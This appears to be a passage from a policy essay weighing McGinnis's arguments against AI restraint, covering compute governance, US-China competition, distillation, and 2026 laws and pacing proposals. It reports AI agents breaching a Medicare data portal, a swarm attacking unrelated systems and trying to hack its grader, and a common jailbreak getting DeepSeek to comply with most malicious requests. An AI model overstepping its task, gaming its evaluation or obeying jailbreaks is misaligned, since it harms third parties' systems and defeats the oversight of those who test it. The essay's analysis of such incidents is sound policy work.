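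Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave the first full account of why compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models almost for free. But chips are physical objects, so suppliers can refuse to sell them and inspectors can count them in a data center. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, or the machines that print them, so a government can track new chips from the factory onward.

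Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to regulate AI through computing power, or compute. Governments could set up an international registry of AI chips, require cloud providers to report large training runs, or block a risky run unless several parties approve it. Some of these ideas still need basic research. An appendix compares compute with uranium. McGinnis had also made a nuclear comparison, but used it to argue that restraint is unworkable.

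Monitoring could also expose private data and trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. This exemption would spare the college laboratories McGinnis had in mind, but monitoring would then miss small, specialized systems, including military ones. A secret attempt at strong AI is now easier to detect than targeting software in a drone, so McGinnis's doubts about verifying a weapons treaty have held up better than his doubts about verifying a ban on strong AI.

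Even a cheap model can require far more hardware than a hobbyist is likely to own. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American developers with a model that seemed to have cost only about $6 million to train. That figure covered only the final training run of the underlying model, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia chips for about two months. A cluster that size is much easier to hide than one of 145,000 chips, but its owner still has to buy the chips from somebody.

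### How long governments can rely on this

The advantage may not last. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which once shared McGinnis's doubts about relinquishment.

Barnett starts from a possible agreement in which states would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and let each other verify compliance. People could keep using existing models, so the agreement would restrict much less than relinquishment as McGinnis defined it.

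Better algorithms weaken such a limit, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. The table shows what that range would mean for someone trying to match Grok 4 in secret with H100 chips, again at 40% of capacity. The last two columns give the wait until a one-year training run would be enough.

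| Hidden hardware | Training time with Grok 4's methods | Wait at 3-fold a year | Wait at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip | 40,000 years | 9.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 chips | 400 years | 5.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 chips | 40 years | 3.3 years | 0.9 years |

On these figures, one chip would be enough within about three to ten years, or sooner if chips get faster. The secret project would need to learn the new methods, and its model would still be far behind the leading models of its day. That lag would offer little protection if a model of the older kind is already dangerous. Developers may also learn to spread a single training run across many clusters, each too small to attract attention.

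Barnett's agreement would therefore have to restrict some research as well as hardware. One way to check compliance is for inspectors to interview leading researchers regularly about their work, which is feasible while few people can advance the field. This resembles Joy's scientific oath, except that inspectors would check whether scientists were keeping it. McGinnis's best objection to the oath still largely applies, since an interviewer may not recognize an important discovery any sooner than the scientist does. Interviews would also achieve little once AI systems can do the research themselves.

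A finished model is far easier to hide than its training. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the result takes only a few. The largest models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers routinely make many copies during training, so a state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. If a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall it.

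Barnett's analysis suggests that governments could enforce a limit only for a short time, perhaps a few years. He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and he recommends preparing early with measures that cost relatively little, such as tamper-resistant location trackers in new chips, fewer direct chip sales to small buyers, and export controls on chipmaking machines.

None of this gives a government a reason to join. The United States or China might refuse to let the other's inspectors into military data centers, even if inspectors could count chips accurately elsewhere. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, but he does not expect today's leaders to accept similar ones for AI unless they believe the alternative is catastrophe.

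### Whether holding back gives up the lead

McGinnis also argued that a country holding back would give an advantage to a worse government. How much it would lose depends on how far ahead it is and on how its rivals keep up.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) cites figures that make the American lead over China look small. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment in AI that year.

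Such scores can understate the difference in ability. Leading models were already close to the maximum score on MMLU, so a weaker model could catch up on the test while remaining less capable. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones on the market, and American companies had stronger models they had not released.

American and Chinese officials disagree about how China has stayed so close. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

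Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. The same Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much it contributed, because a company's model combines its own research with what it learned from a rival's answers.

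The dispute matters for McGinnis's argument because a country that depends on copying cannot easily overtake the country it copies. Suppose the leader improves by 12 units a year and is 6 units ahead. The follower could improve by 6 units a year alone and copies the rest. If the leader slows to 8 units a year, the follower has less to copy and stays behind. But if the follower could improve by 10 units a year alone, it would gain 2 units a year on the slowed leader and catch up after three years.

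If the leader stops completely, either follower catches up in a year or less. McGinnis's objection is therefore much stronger against a unilateral ban than against a modest slowdown. Copying is also a problem for his own plan, since a country whose rivals can distill its best models will struggle to keep the head start he wanted for friendly AI.

The United States can also try to slow China directly. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chips and action against distillation, and says these measures could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake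 the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading. If Chhabra is right, the United States has more room to slow down safely than McGinnis supposed.

### Dropping rules to win a race

Abiri is one of the few legal scholars to cite McGinnis's essay in this debate, in a footnote that describes it as a case for supporting friendly AI with light regulation. He criticizes the more recent idea that a country should drop safety rules until it has won the AI race and deal with the risks afterwards, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that this makes sense only if an early lead lasts, rules slow developers down substantially, and the security a country gains by leading outweighs the new dangers.

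His evidence that leads are short supports his case less than he suggests. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little by dropping its rules, but it could also lose its lead after a fairly short delay.

Abiri gives examples from other industries to show that rules need not slow developers much. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut their authorization time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both examples compare a slow approval process with a faster one. They offer a useful lesson for AI, that a government can reduce the delay its rules cause, but no evidence that developers would have been slower without any rules.

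China provides a more direct test. Since August 2023 its rules have required companies to register public chatbots and have them assessed for security. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months. Abiri reports that once regulators had standardized the paperwork, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. So China imposed binding rules during the race and still narrowed the gap. But it also dropped a plan to license every such product in advance, apparently to help its companies.

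Abiri's third point is the most important for the essay. He argues that carelessly developed AI would make cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control more likely, and that racing spreads these dangers to everyone because rivals soon acquire the same capabilities. As in the two-state example, each country then cites the others' lack of rules as a reason to drop its own.

Some rules, however, benefit a country whatever its rivals do. If an American test stops an American model from helping someone design a pathogen, it protects people in the United States even if China has no such test. A state has a selfish reason to adopt that kind of rule, as long as the protection outweighs the slowdown in its AI development. McGinnis's military argument is strongest against limits on how capable AI may become, because those limits benefit a country much less if its rivals ignore them.

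### Which developers have been careless

McGinnis wrote that the United States and other advanced industrial nations "can be better trusted" to take account of the dangers of strong AI in weapons. The civilian record of American companies in 2026 gives reason to doubt this.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

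The incident that did most to change opinion in the industry involved OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, though he also says similar, less severe incidents happened there and at other companies.

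Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. McGinnis expected developers in advanced countries to take safety seriously if the government gave them an incentive. At OpenAI, the pressure to release products seems to have outweighed the concerns of people within the company.

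Chinese developers publish much less about their failures, so it is hard to say whether they are more careful. A company that discloses 19 incidents may be safer than one that discloses none. China's chatbot rules are binding, but they deal largely with political content, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values". A model can satisfy censors and still be easy to misuse.

The best American companies do better than Chinese ones in the available safety comparisons. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on safety. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, and two other American companies, Meta and xAI, a D, while two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, failed. The institute cautioned that its grades reward public disclosure and self-regulation, which are less common among Chinese companies.

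That September the US government's AI testing center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center works for a government that wants American models to beat their foreign competitors, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

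These results give McGinnis some support on misuse, but they provide little evidence about which country's agents are more likely to slip out of control, the danger he was discussing. Grades also vary widely among American developers, so a policy of trusting them as a group would include some that do little better than the Chinese developers.

As McGinnis pointed out in his 2017 reply to Musk, an open society has the advantage that outsiders can criticize researchers. American journalists reported the warnings inside OpenAI, and METR investigated the Hugging Face incident. But this criticism came after the agents had attacked other people's computers. It can improve the next system only if the company or a government acts on it.

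### The laws that now exist

McGinnis's doubts about global bans have held up, since no country has agreed to give up strong AI. But governments have passed binding rules that stop well short of a ban.

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and developers of such models must also assess and reduce serious dangers. Regulators can apply this threshold without understanding how a model works, which partly avoids McGinnis's objection that government knows too little to write requirements.

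Other parts of the Act have faced the same objection. The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026. A month before the deadline, it postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. European officials also worried about falling behind in AI, so the delay supports McGinnis's view that competition discourages regulation. But the EU did not repeal the rules, and in December 2026 a new ban on apps that make fake nude images took effect.

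American states have acted too. Fudan University researchers quote Amodei as saying that Anthropic helped pass AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Only a few well-known companies can afford to train such a model. The laws are modest and came late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

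### Voluntary promises and plans for a slowdown

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?*). The one-page text refers only vaguely to possible future laws.

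The administration has since set deadlines. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company that misses these deadlines will face embarrassment, but the Accord sets out no penalty. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the Accord as companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu reports.

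Amodei agrees with McGinnis about bans but wants something stronger. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But he also thinks companies must slow down. His three-step plan is to place outside evaluators in each company with the same kind of access as employees, have democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

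Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with such evaluators. It cannot take the second alone. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support. His November essay outlines a law that would include audits, limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace for the whole industry. These proposals are not yet binding.

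Amodei's reason for changing his mind partly supports McGinnis's earlier judgment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense even in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study how to prevent this. If he is right, restraint in 2010 would have done very little for safety, even if it had succeeded.

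Critics doubt that the companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leader gains if everyone agrees to keep their current positions. McGinnis's suspicion of licensing in 2023 applies here too. But Karpf reaches the opposite conclusion from McGinnis about government, because he thinks regulation can change the commercial incentives that make the race dangerous.

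On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

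In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can improve what a model does without improving its predictions of text. McGinnis had doubted that government could define even an intermediate goal for friendly AI, and the companies that build the models have not yet agreed on how to measure the capabilities they propose to limit.

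Both plans would leave China free to continue unless it joined. Support for approaching China has grown inside the AI industry. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that American and Chinese officials jointly prepare ways to verify an agreement before they need one.

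So far the two governments have done much less. In September the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline lets each side warn the other without admitting inspectors or slowing its own research, the two things McGinnis expected rival states to refuse.
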